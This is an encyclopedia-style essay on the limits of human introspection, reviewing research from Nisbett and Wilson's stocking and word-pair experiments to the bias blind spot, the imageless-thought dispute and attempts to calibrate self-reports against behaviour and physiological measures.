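# Metacognition and the limits of knowing one's own feelings and motives

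## What a report of a feeling or motive claims

Self-knowledge is what a person knows about their own mind, including what they feel, want and believe, and why they act as they do. Other people mostly learn about it through self-report, which is anything a person says about their own feelings, motives, reasons or thoughts, however they arrived at it. One way to arrive at it is introspection, or forming a judgement about one's own current or very recent mental state by attending to it. People also judge how far to trust what they find, which is an example of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Descartes held that nobody could be wrong about their own current thoughts, and in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) finds similar convictions in Aristotle, Augustine and Locke. Few philosophers go that far today, but most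 still think that people know some of their own thoughts with an authority no one else has. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how far that authority extends.

Someone who says "I turned down the job because of the commute, and I feel relieved" explicitly claims that she feels relief now and that the commute caused her decision. A listener will usually take her to imply two more claims. One is that she has a standing motive, since people rarely refuse a job over a commute unless they value time at home above pay or advancement. The other is a prediction that she will go on being glad she refused. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For instance, she might really be relieved but have refused because the interviewer frightened her. Each claim therefore needs its own criterion, an independent measure to check it against.

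| Claim | What could check it | Main weakness of that check |
|---|---|---|
| Present feeling: "I feel relieved" | Expression, bodily arousal and behaviour at the time | None of these is the feeling itself, so a mismatch does not show which one misleads |
| Cause: "because of the commute" | Her choices among many jobs that differ in commute, pay and hours | The choices may show her usual habits and miss what tipped this one decision |
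| Standing motive: time at home matters more to her than pay | Her conduct over months or years | The same conduct can serve several motives |
| Prediction: she will stay glad | Her feelings later on | She never tries the job she refused, and the later feeling reaches others as another self-report |

In conversation, people make all four claims in the same tone of voice, but introspection could support only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits the term to what is going on in a person's own mind now or was going on a moment ago. On that definition, nobody can know by introspection alone that they will feel depressed if their candidate loses in November. According to the entry, philosophers of mind also generally do not think people can introspect their character traits directly. The relief fits the definition, but the prediction and the standing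 motive mostly do not. Most of the dispute is about the cause.

Even the claim about a present state is hard to check. Research on mind-wandering shows one way to do it. Experimenters interrupt people at unpredictable moments during a task and ask whether their thoughts were on it. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, review evidence that such reports deserve some trust. Reaction times become more erratic just before people report that their minds had wandered, and the reports also correlate with changes in pupil size and in the brain's electrical activity. People cannot sense these signals in themselves, so they could hardly have based their answers on them. But in one experiment in the review, people reported more mind-wandering after the kind of trial that tends to cause errors than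 after routine trials, so they may have partly inferred their state of mind from how the task was going.

### Contents and causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the paper that set the terms of the modern debate, opens with questions such as "Why did you take that job?" Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, and that they have little or no direct access to the process that produced the choice. Their stocking and word-pair experiments became the best-known support for this view.

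They wrote that people know many facts of their personal history, what they are attending to at a given moment, and their current sensations. They made a weaker claim about emotions, evaluations and plans, which was that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit the person with more knowledge of these than any observer has. On this view, people lack access to the causal process that leads from a situation to a feeling or a choice, as distinct from these contents of the mind. Kane and colleagues complain that many sceptics about introspection cite the paper but forget that frequent error about why one feels something does not imply frequent error about what one feels.

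The two are easy to confuse because thinking produces contents that a person can remember. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who tried to say how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which happened to be the same. The uncle's name probably did come to mind first, but that does not explain how he retrieved it. In the same way, the woman who refused the job may correctly remember picturing herself in traffic. That the picture moved her to refuse is a further claim, which her memory of it does not settle.

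Reports also don't divide cleanly into contents and causes. Relief is usually relief at something, so "I feel relieved" already includes a view of what caused the feeling. Kane and colleagues notice a similar problem when researchers ask people whether their minds had wandered on purpose. The answer includes a view of how the mind-wandering began, even though the question seems to be about the state itself.

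Nisbett and Wilson's own review also contains evidence that is hard to reconcile with their confidence about contents. In a 1969 study by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, people agreed to repeat a learning task with electric shocks. Those given only a weak reason for doing so learned faster and showed a smaller skin response to the shocks than those given a good reason, yet they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful. They may have failed to notice that the pain had lessened, or the pain may have been the same, with learning and skin response being poor measures of it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and this is the weakness in the table's first row.

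### Three accounts of where self-reports come from

On the oldest account, people detect at least some of their own mental states directly, by a route that nobody else can use. Locke compared this to an inner sense. In the job example, the woman's relief itself causes her judgement that she is relieved, and she needs no evidence from her behaviour. Modern defenders restrict the claim. According to Carruthers, the philosophers Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves as an outsider would, and sometimes know their thoughts directly. He objects that none of them has a principled account of when each happens.

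The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed something close to the reverse in the late 1960s. According to his self-perception theory, people learn their own attitudes and emotions partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. The fainter or more ambiguous the inner cues, the more a person is in the position of an outside observer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone might infer that they like Thai food from the fact that they keep driving across town to get it. This is self-inference, which means working out one's own state from behaviour, situation or general theories. The woman would notice that she said no and has slept well since, and conclude that she must be relieved.

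Carruthers gives a different account, which he had already defended in *How we know our own minds* (2009). He argues that people know their own beliefs, decisions and intentions by using the same faculty they use to work out what others think, which psychologists call mindreading. This faculty works only on what the senses and imagination supply. In one's own case that includes inner speech and mental images as well as outward behaviour, so a person sitting silent and still has plenty to interpret, which a theory based on outward behaviour alone would struggle to explain. According to a review of his book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows that people have access to sensations, and to current feelings of wanting or liking, without interpretation. The woman could therefore feel her relief without interpreting anything, but she would know of her judgement that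 the commute was too long only by interpreting words or mental images.

A commentator on Carruthers's essay raises a difficulty. Suppose someone hears "university fees should not be raised" in inner speech and concludes that they believe this. They seem to need some reason to think their inner speech usually matches their beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could have checked that without another way of knowing the beliefs. The commentator allows that "interpretation" may mean something less than inference from evidence, in which case the difficulty might not arise.

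The accounts differ in how they explain a set of experiments in which students write an essay for a conclusion they oppose, such as a rise in tuition fees. Some students believe they have little choice. Others sign a form saying they agree freely, and only these students later report milder opposition to the rise. Bem's simple explanation is that a student sees herself freely arguing for higher fees and concludes, as a stranger might, that she does not much mind them. In 1970, he and Keith McConnell also asked essay writers to recall their views from a week earlier, which the experimenters had on record. Students in the comparison group remembered accurately, but those whose attitudes had shifted said they had held the new view all along.

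Carruthers thinks discomfort leads the writers to change their stated attitudes. Freely arguing for something bad makes them feel bad, and the feeling lifts once they give an answer that makes the act look better. If a questionnaire first asks how important the topic is, they call it unimportant and leave their opposition unchanged. People even shift their stated attitudes after arguing for what they believe, if they come to think the essay will have bad consequences. A stranger judging by the essay alone would have no reason to expect this shift, so it counts against the simplest version of Bem's theory.

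This evidence counts less clearly against direct access, because the writers may have changed their minds and then reported the new belief correctly. Carruthers replies that the change occurs only if they get a chance to express a view, and that no plausible mechanism would let a question alone produce a new belief. His second claim is weaker, since people often make up their minds when asked, and some philosophers hold that a person's judgement about their own attitude can help to create it.

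### The reporter and the well-informed observer

A more general test, called an observer control, compares the woman's answers with a friend's. The friend knows the salary, the route to the office and how the woman behaved that week, and is asked why she refused and how she feels. Nisbett and Wilson wanted this kind of comparison to replace the usual standard, on which a correct report was enough to show awareness. They would credit a person with awareness of an influence only if the report was more accurate than the guesses of observers who had a general description of the situation and the response. If any acquaintance would have named the commute, the woman's correct answer is no evidence that she found it by looking inward.

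If she has direct access to a state, she should judge it more accurately than the friend does, with the largest advantage when her behavior reveals nothing about it. On Bem's theory, the two should be equally accurate and make the same mistakes wherever her inner cues are faint. On Carruthers's, she may well judge her thoughts more accurately than the friend does because she can draw on her inner speech, but she should make the same kinds of mistakes people make about each other. Her advantage should shrink if the friend learned what had been going through her mind. For the causes of her responses, Nisbett and Wilson expected the two to be equally accurate, and in their experiments outsiders' guesses closely resembled participants' reports.

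When a person explains her own feelings better than an observer does, she may be using private information that bears on the cause rather than observing the cause at work. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers. He can explain his bad mood at a party better than an onlooker can because he remembers his past reactions. Observers from another subculture may also do worse only because they have different theories about what causes feelings. A 40-year-old who is asked how loud music would affect his own enjoyment of a party will probably say the music would spoil it, while an 18-year-old who was there says that it helped. Nisbett and Wilson expect the 40-year-old to do well if he is asked how the music affected the 18-year-old. A fair comparison needs an observer who knows the background of the person reporting and answers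 about that person, but giving an observer someone else's lifetime of private memories is close to impossible.

When people judge their own states less accurately than observers do, the result is also hard to interpret. The review of *The Opacity of Mind* distinguishes how people access their own states from how reliable the resulting beliefs are. Someone could access a state without interpretation and still be mostly wrong about it, just as eyesight is direct but can mislead. Someone who relied wholly on interpretation could be right more often than any observer, because evidence is easier to get in one's own case. Accuracy scores therefore show only who is more accurate. To find out whether a report relied on interpretation, an experimenter has to look at the pattern of mistakes and at what happens when the evidence changes.

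### Accuracy, confidence and the feeling of insight

Accuracy is agreement between a report and its criterion. Confidence is how likely the person thinks they are to be right. The feeling of insight is the sense of having seen one's reason rather than guessed at it. A person can have any of these without the others.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people feel certain about a cause when there are few candidates, when the one they pick is vivid and plausible, and when they have seen it occur with the same outcome before. The commute meets all of these conditions, and would do so even if it had played no part in the decision. They thought the proposal could be tested, since people should be more certain about vivid, plausible causes that had no effect than about real causes that are neither vivid nor plausible. Their immediate support for it was an appeal to the reader's own introspection,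 even though their paper questions whether introspection can identify causes. Introspecting again also could not show that the first introspection was accurate.

Carruthers explains the feeling of insight into one's own mind without requiring the insight to be real. He suggests that the mindreading faculty contains a shortcut: if someone thinks that they are in a certain mental state, then they are in it. A listener who doubts what another person says can slow down and ask whether the speaker is lying or mistaken. With inner speech, the shortcut leads people to accept their first interpretation without such questions. They don't notice that they have interpreted the words, so the result feels like direct knowledge.

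Everyday experience seldom corrects people's feeling that they know why they feel or act as they do. Nisbett and Wilson imagine an insomniac who blames stress for his sleeplessness and can always find some stress to point to. If he sleeps soundly during the most stressful week of his life, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him.

### Wilson's wider claim

Wilson later extended the argument from the causes of particular choices to much of mental life. He used the term "adaptive unconscious" for processes that people cannot bring to consciousness but that still shape their judgements, feelings and conduct. Freud's unconscious, by contrast, holds painful material that the mind has pushed out of awareness. In their review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) treat the success of repression as controversial and regard simple inaccessibility as the more common obstacle to self-knowledge.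 They write that introspection cannot directly reach processes involved in perception, motor learning, personality, attitudes and self-esteem, and they also discuss nonconscious motives. They suggest that people can learn about these processes and motives by watching their own behaviour or by trying to see themselves as others do, although both methods face major obstacles.

This position is bolder than the one from 1977, because it attributes to people nonconscious motives that last for years, not just hidden causes of single acts. It is also easier to overstate. The National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) lists misread emotional reactions, mistaken preferences and false predictions of happiness as errors people make about themselves, yet holds that there is most likely no better informant on a person's inner experience than that person. Wilson's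 claim would be weakened if people regularly identified the causes of their choices more accurately than observers with the same background, or if their stated motives matched their conduct when nothing outward revealed those motives.

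## Why introspection cannot certify itself

Someone who doubts a report about their own mind can look again, more carefully. In the early 1900s, two groups of experimental psychologists tried to settle this way whether conscious thinking always involves images, which included words heard in the mind as well as pictures. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, held that all experience consists of sensory elements, so anyone who examined a thought closely enough would find images or sensations in it. Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg reported thoughts that contained neither.

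Both men had studied with Wilhelm Wundt, and both rejected the limits he set on introspection. Wundt believed that deliberately watching an experience distorts or destroys it. He compared psychologists who tried this to Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a bog by his own hair. In Wundt's experiments, people made only simple judgements about sensations, and he left the study of thought to other methods. *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*, by the philosopher Maja Spener, recounts how Wundt's students instead had people describe an experience in detail just after it happened, while the experimenter asked questions. This allowed psychologists to study thinking in the laboratory, but the descriptions depended on memory, the experimenter's hints could influence them, and nobody could independently check that the experience had occurred.

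In 1912, Titchener wrote optimistically that more methodical observations, made under varied conditions, would either bring two observers into agreement or show why they disagreed. But each side could discount whatever the other found. Titchener said that the Würzburg observers had mistaken combinations of sensations for something non-sensory, or had let their theory influence their descriptions. If they looked again and still found no image, he could say that the image was very faint. The Würzburg psychologists could reply that an observer who looks for an image long enough will produce one. The argument went on for decades, and psychologists often cite it as a reason their discipline gave up introspection, although the rise of behaviourism in the United States mattered too.

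### What the observers agreed about

In *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, Monson and Hurlburt (1993) reviewed introspections from Titchener's laboratory and from Würzburg. They concluded that observers on both sides of the dispute over imageless thought had mostly described the same experience, which the theorists then interpreted differently. The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006) explains how this could happen. When an observer could not break a thought down into images, Titchener's side recorded a failure of analysis, or an image "too faint to describe". At Würzburg, the same report would have counted as an imageless thought.

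If this is right, the theorists caused the deadlock, and introspection deserves less of the blame. But the blog's author found the review of the old studies neither scholarly nor theoretically deep. Spener's history is also evidence against this view. She writes that once experimenters asked for free descriptions, some theoretical differences tended to appear in the reports themselves, not just in psychologists' interpretations of them. If so, the two laboratories may have had no neutral observations in common.

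Hurlburt also has a stake in this, because he reports the same kind of thought in his own research. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what they were experiencing when it went off, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within a day. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) describes a study of 30 students in which 22% of the sampled moments included a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. One woman in their research had been wondering whether the internet provider NetZero was cheaper than Cox Cable. She worded the thought in four ways during the interview, but when the interviewer suggested words or pictures as possible descriptions, she said she was "just thinking about it".

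Carruthers objected in 1996 that people who report wordless thinking infer what they must have been thinking and mistake the inference for an observation. Hurlburt and Akhter reply that someone making up a plausible answer would be unlikely to choose wordless thinking, since many participants at first believe it is impossible. This is a good reason to doubt that these participants are reporting their own theories. It doesn't rule out Titchener's faint images, though, and Hurlburt and Akhter concede that telling an extremely faint image from no image is difficult if not impossible.

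In their study, eight of the 30 students had no wordless thoughts in any of their samples, while others had them in up to 80%. The observers at Cornell and Würzburg may have differed in the same way, in which case both sides of the old dispute could have been right. More introspection could not have shown whether the observers differed or one laboratory had made a mistake. Even complete agreement would not have shown that the reports were accurate, because observers with the same training can share the same error.

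### The circularity argument

The philosopher William Alston called the underlying problem epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief in order to show that the same source is reliable. His main example, in a 1986 paper on the subject, was sense perception. Someone might list all the occasions on which she seemed to see a cup and there really was a cup, and conclude from this perfect record that her eyesight is reliable. But she knows there was a cup each time only because she saw it. Applied to introspection, the argument goes like this:

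1. To show that her introspection is accurate, a person needs cases in which she judged that she was in some mental state and was in fact in it.
2. If she confirms those cases by introspecting again, she must already trust introspection in order to accept the result.
3. A person whose introspection was wrong in a consistent way would also get matching results.
4. Matching results therefore give her no reason to think that she is accurate rather than consistently wrong.
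5. She needs evidence from another source, such as behaviour or bodily signs.
6. But people learned which behaviour and bodily signs go with which feelings partly by introspecting.
7. So the other evidence relies on introspection too, at one remove.

Alston pointed out that this reasoning is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the woman with the cups never uses "my eyesight is reliable" as a premise. He even allowed that if her eyesight is reliable, she could become justified in believing that it is. But a fortune-teller could defend her crystal ball in the same way, by consulting it about its past successes. Since this method would support any source equally well, it can't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

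None of this suggests that introspection is inaccurate. Introspecting again can even expose a mistake. If the woman who turned down the job judges that she feels relief, and a second later that she feels only dread, either her feelings have changed or at least one judgement is wrong. Feelings do change that quickly, so conflicting reports are weaker evidence of error than conflicting measurements of a table.

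Confidence in an introspective judgement cannot show that it is accurate either. In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener (2015) imagines telling a friend that you have a headache, and hearing that you can't have one because you aren't wearing your "headache face". You would still believe you had a headache. People hold many introspective judgements this firmly, but someone who was consistently wrong might be just as confident.

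The same argument applies to perception and memory, but few people worry about it. One difference is that people can check perception and memory in several ways that are unlikely to fail together. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) gives the example of a swimmer's judgement of how warm a pool is, which anyone who doubts it can check by dipping in a toe. They can also use a thermometer, and someone who doubts a memory can check a diary. All of these checks rely on perception at some point, so they don't escape the circle completely. But for all of them to mislead, several people and instruments would have to go wrong in the same direction. With introspection, nobody else can inspect the state, and no instrument detects feelings as such.

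This difference matters most for the woman's relief and much less for her claim about the commute. A researcher can check that claim against her choices among other jobs, and doesn't need introspection to know what it means when she refuses one. Step 6 therefore fails for many claims about causes and motives, which can be checked in ways that a report of a present feeling cannot.

### Calibrating introspection

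In 2004, the philosopher Alvin Goldman compared introspection to a scientific instrument, which a scientist has to calibrate by finding out where it gives good results. Calibrating introspection means asking which kinds of their own states people judge accurately, and under what conditions. This is a more limited task than proving that introspection works, and the answer could well be that people are good at judging some states and hopeless at judging others. Even the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts many reports of present experience, thinks some features of visual experience are too obvious to get wrong.

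Spener proposes looking for things people can do only because they know their own states. A birdwatcher focuses binoculars by judging whether things look fuzzy and turning the wheel until they look sharp. A diner who doesn't want to overspend or go to bed hungry chooses between a large and a small pizza by judging how hungry she feels. A parent with five errands to run before the shops close notices that her thoughts are racing and makes herself slow down to plan properly. According to Spener, it is rational to treat a range of introspective judgements as knowledge when doing so helps to explain such an ability. The diner could choose the right size once by luck, but if she can do so reliably, she seems to have information about her hunger.

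This approach is attractive because other people can see whether the task succeeds. They can check whether the birdwatcher identifies a distant sandpiper, or how much pizza is left on the plate, without asking either person to introspect again.

The argument's weakness is that people might succeed without introspecting. Spener considers a diner who always orders a medium pizza because it has worked before. She replies that her argument needs only some cases in which people do gauge their hunger. She also accepts that some philosophers will class hunger judgements as perception of the body rather than introspection, and is willing to change the example. The binoculars example raises a similar problem. Many philosophers of perception hold that people who try to attend to their visual experience end up attending to the objects they see. If so, the birdwatcher may just turn the wheel until he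 can make out the markings on the wing, without forming any judgement about his own mind.

Where the explanation works, it supports fairly coarse judgements, such as whether someone is very hungry or only slightly so. It helps little with imageless thought, because no everyday task seems to go wrong when a person misses a faint image. It also helps little with explanations of particular choices, because the woman could go on choosing suitable jobs for years without knowing what decided any one choice.

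The philosopher Matthias Michel draws on Hasok Chang's history of temperature measurement to argue that one imperfect measure can correct another. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot or cold things felt, but they now trust a thermometer over their own sense of temperature. Michel's example is an old demonstration in which a person puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in the same lukewarm bucket. The water feels cool to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other.

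Mckilliam accepts Michel's conclusion but not the example. A bucket of water has roughly one temperature, so the sensations in the two hands contradict each other even without a thermometer, whereas people's experiences may really differ. He therefore considers two buckets that feel different but give the same thermometer reading. The buckets could differ in temperature, so the sensations are not contradictory. But thermometer readings and sensations agree so often that they must usually have a common cause. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer readings in this case, the best explanation is that the person's sensations were misleading.

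He then applies this reasoning to mental imagery. Psychologists usually measure its vividness with a questionnaire that asks people to picture various scenes and rate the images from "no image at all" to as vivid as normal vision. Some people report no visual imagery whatever, which psychologists call aphantasia. They might just be using words more cautiously than everyone else, but in recent experiments they also responded differently:

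- When experimenters show a green grid to one eye and a red grid to the other, people see the two colours alternately. Imagining one of the grids beforehand usually makes people more likely to see it first. In a 2018 study, this effect was almost absent in people with aphantasia.
- In a 2021 study, their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose less than other people's when they read frightening stories. It did not differ significantly when they looked at frightening pictures.
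- In a 2022 study, their pupils responded normally to real shapes but showed no significant response when they tried to imagine the same shapes.

Modest self-description would not explain these differences. The first test still depends on people saying which grid they see, but the other two do not. Another 2022 finding fits less well, because people with low vividness scores, like other people, took longer to compare two shapes when they had to rotate one of them further in their minds.

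With measures like these, researchers could begin to detect individual errors. If someone claimed to have vivid imagery but showed none of the usual effects, and the experimenters could find no fault with the tests, the best explanation would eventually be that the person was mistaken. It is harder to judge someone who denies having imagery but shows all the effects, because they might be wrong or might have imagery that never becomes conscious. Telling people *not* to imagine a red apple also makes them more likely to see red first, which some philosophers take as evidence of unconscious imagery. Mckilliam thinks researchers could settle this by looking for a third group, whose thinking and brain activity differed from those of both ordinary imagers and people with aphantasia.

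Researchers still have to rely partly on judgement when deciding which measure to believe. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can locate and even identify objects that they deny seeing, a condition called blindsight. Researchers dispute whether these people see unconsciously or have faint conscious vision that they fail to acknowledge. Mckilliam admits that researchers are likely to choose the answer that fits the theory of consciousness they already favour, although he thinks further evidence can narrow the choice.

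Some of the circularity also remains. Researchers treat pupil size as a sign of conscious imagery because it varies with what people report. They can use the pattern across many people to overrule one person's report, but they could not use it to discover that everyone was wrong in the same way. Suppose people rated their images from 1 to 4 and everyone's rating was one point too high. Subtracting a point from every rating would not change the correlation between the ratings and pupil size. This kind of calibration can show whose imagery is more vivid, and perhaps who has none, but it can't show that the average person's images are as vivid as that person believes.

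### Looking inward for bias

People also use introspection to check whether their judgements are fair. An employer who wonders whether she favoured a friend's application may search her thoughts for any wish to favour him. If she finds only thoughts about his qualifications, she concludes that she was fair. An employer who had favoured her friend without noticing would find the same thoughts and draw the same conclusion, as in step 3 of the circularity argument. To judge whether a colleague was fair, she looks at whom he hired, because she can't search his thoughts.

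Psychologists use the term "introspection illusion" for trusting this inward search too much. It is one explanation for the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less prone to bias than other people. Emily Pronin and colleagues first demonstrated the blind spot in 2002. They described eight biases to participants, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked them how much they and the average American showed each one. Participants rated themselves as less biased, but not as significantly less prone to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long tasks take. Pronin's group argued that people can observe these ordinary failings in themselves, whereas biases operate outside awareness.

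In a second study, participants compared themselves with others on traits such as dependability and selfishness, then read that most people flatter themselves in such comparisons. A large majority of those who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate or even too modest.

The original samples were small, ranging from 24 to 91 people. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the work, registering their plans before collecting data. Their bias ratings came from 45 students in Hong Kong and two online samples of 303 and 621 Americans. The table gives the gaps between ratings of self and others as Cohen's d, the average gap divided by a measure of how much people vary. Positive numbers mean people rated themselves as less prone than others.

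| Gap between self and others | Pronin and colleagues | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary failings | −0.28, not clearly different from zero | 0.34 |
| How much larger the gap was for biases | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The blind spot replicated well. In the largest sample, people rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.7 on a nine-point scale and the average American's at 6.5. But the new participants also thought themselves less prone to ordinary failings such as procrastination, rating themselves at 5.5 and the average American at 6.3. Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original study was probably too small to detect this. The result weakens the case for the introspection illusion, because people can see their own procrastination and still rate themselves better than others. Some of the blind spot must come from something else, such as a general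 wish to look good. The introspection illusion could still explain why the gap was larger for biases, though people may also find it more insulting to be called biased than a procrastinator.

After reading about self-flattery, 82% of the largest sample denied that objective measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Some of them may have been right, since the figure includes participants who had not flattered themselves, and some people really are more dependable than average. The bias ratings show that the group as a whole was probably too generous to itself, but they can't show which individuals were wrong, because nobody measured how biased each person was.

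In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately people report the influence of biases on their own judgements. In two studies with 727 participants in total, people completed tasks that each induced one of 11 well-known biases. These included anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate towards it, and the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spills over into judgements of others. Participants then said whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, their reports correlated with the actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate. Morris and colleagues conclude that people are not inherently unaware of their biases.

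At a correlation of 0.3, the reports account for about 9% of the variation in actual influence, and at 0.45, about 20%. That leaves plenty of room for error, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that looking inward for bias reveals nothing useful. Participants may still have inferred the influence rather than detected it directly. Someone who remembers seeing the number 900 just before giving a suspiciously high estimate could work out what happened, and so could an observer who had watched. Comparing participants' reports with observers' judgments would help to distinguish inference from direct detection.

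The two findings are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the overall level of the reports. Imagine three people whose true susceptibility to bias is 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale, and who rate themselves at 2, 4 and 6. Their self-ratings correlate perfectly with their true susceptibility. But if each of them correctly rates the average person at 5, their average self-rating of 4 still produces a bias blind spot.

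The studies also asked different questions. Pronin's participants judged their general tendencies, while those in the 2025 studies judged tasks they had just done. A person may remember relying on an arbitrary number in one task and still not think that such numbers generally sway her. If so, people would find their biases more easily by asking themselves about a particular, recent judgement than by asking whether they are biased in general.

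### Skill at judging one's own skill

Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who are bad at something often cannot tell, because judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't use them to find her own mistakes. In tests of humour, grammar and logic, participants in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. In one study, low scorers judged their results more accurately after a short training in logic, which fits the explanation.

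Critics reply that much of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. If everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25. Luck on the test exaggerates the pattern, because the lowest scorers include people who did worse than they usually would. The question is whether low scorers have poorer metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. This differs from overall overconfidence, which is a form of metacognitive bias. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared intelligence test scores with self-estimates from 929 people and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less precisely. A year later, Rachel Jansen and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with large samples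 and a statistical model that allowed for the artefact. They found that low scorers in grammar and logic were worse at telling whether their answers were correct. Kruger and Dunning's explanation may therefore hold for some skills, but the gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles is poor evidence for it.

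## The stocking and word-pair experiments

For their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small experiments. In each, they changed a single detail of a situation, measured whether it affected people's responses, and then asked people whether it had. They mostly avoided deception and chose topics that people had little reason to lie about. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

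### Word pairs

In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and later did a word-association task. One of the pairs was "ocean-moon", which the experimenters hoped would make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The list included eight such pairs, and all eight made their target answers more common, doubling the frequency from 10% to 20% on average.

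Right after the task, the experimenters asked the students an open-ended question about why they had given each answer. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. For each target word, they compared students who had learned the pair with students who had not, to estimate how many the pair had influenced. They then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. Accurate reports would have given a figure near 100%, but the figures ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported the influence, and for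 others many more students reported it than had probably experienced it.

The doubling also means that about half the students who gave a target answer after learning its pair would have given it anyway. One of them may well have said "Tide" because his mother used it. For the others, the pair may have worked only because Tide was already familiar, and Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their cues may have been necessary but not sufficient for a response. The students as a group left out something that had influenced them, but nobody can say that any particular student's reason was false.

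In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) blamed errors like these on the questions people were asked. They argued that people can report what they are attending to during a task and can remember some of it afterwards, but have to infer an answer when asked about something they never attended to. Questions about motives and reasons often force people to infer, as do general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?" Leading questions cause a further problem, because someone can agree that they broke a problem into smaller goals without consulting any memory of solving it. If they immediately name the goals, they probably did consult that memory.

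Delay explains little here, because the students answered straight after the task. The leading question better explains the 244% figure, since asking about the word pairs suggests that they mattered. The point about attention also holds, but it doesn't make the students' reasons any more accurate. If "ocean-moon" made a student more likely to say "Tide" but he never thought of the connection, he had no memory of it to report and could only infer a reason. Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson about this. They are more optimistic about reports of thoughts that people did attend to, but nobody asked these students to describe such thoughts.

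### Stockings

In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked them to explain their choice. Asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. In a similar survey of 378 people, the rightmost of four different nightgowns was also the favourite. The experimenters noticed the position effect while trying, without success, to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled.

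Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that position probably wasn't the immediate cause of the choices, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. People usually examine a row of items from left to right, as the experimenters confirmed these shoppers did. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last one. She prefers the second pair to the first, then the third to the second, and ends up with the fourth. She has compared quality throughout without considering position. Newell and Shanks liken her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

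Because of this objection, the shoppers' denials no longer count as clear mistakes. To show that they were wrong about how they chose, the interviewer needed to ask whether they had compared each pair with the one before. But the objection does not make their reasons correct. A shopper who says she chose the fourth pair for its quality has correctly named what she was comparing, but the fourth pair was no better than the first, and she left out that she chose it because it came last. The rule also can't explain everyone's behaviour, because if all the shoppers had followed it, nobody would have chosen the pair on the left.

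The stocking experiment is an unusual test of self-knowledge because the stockings were identical, so any reason that cited a difference in quality had to be wrong. It shows what people say when asked to justify a choice they had no good reason to make. They may explain their choices more accurately when they do have a reason.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking experiment, objects instead that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair without knowing what made her choose that pair. This is a reasonable defence of introspection about deciding, but it doesn't support her explanation of why she chose as she did.

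### Crediting the wrong cause

People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted that it would have done so for them too.

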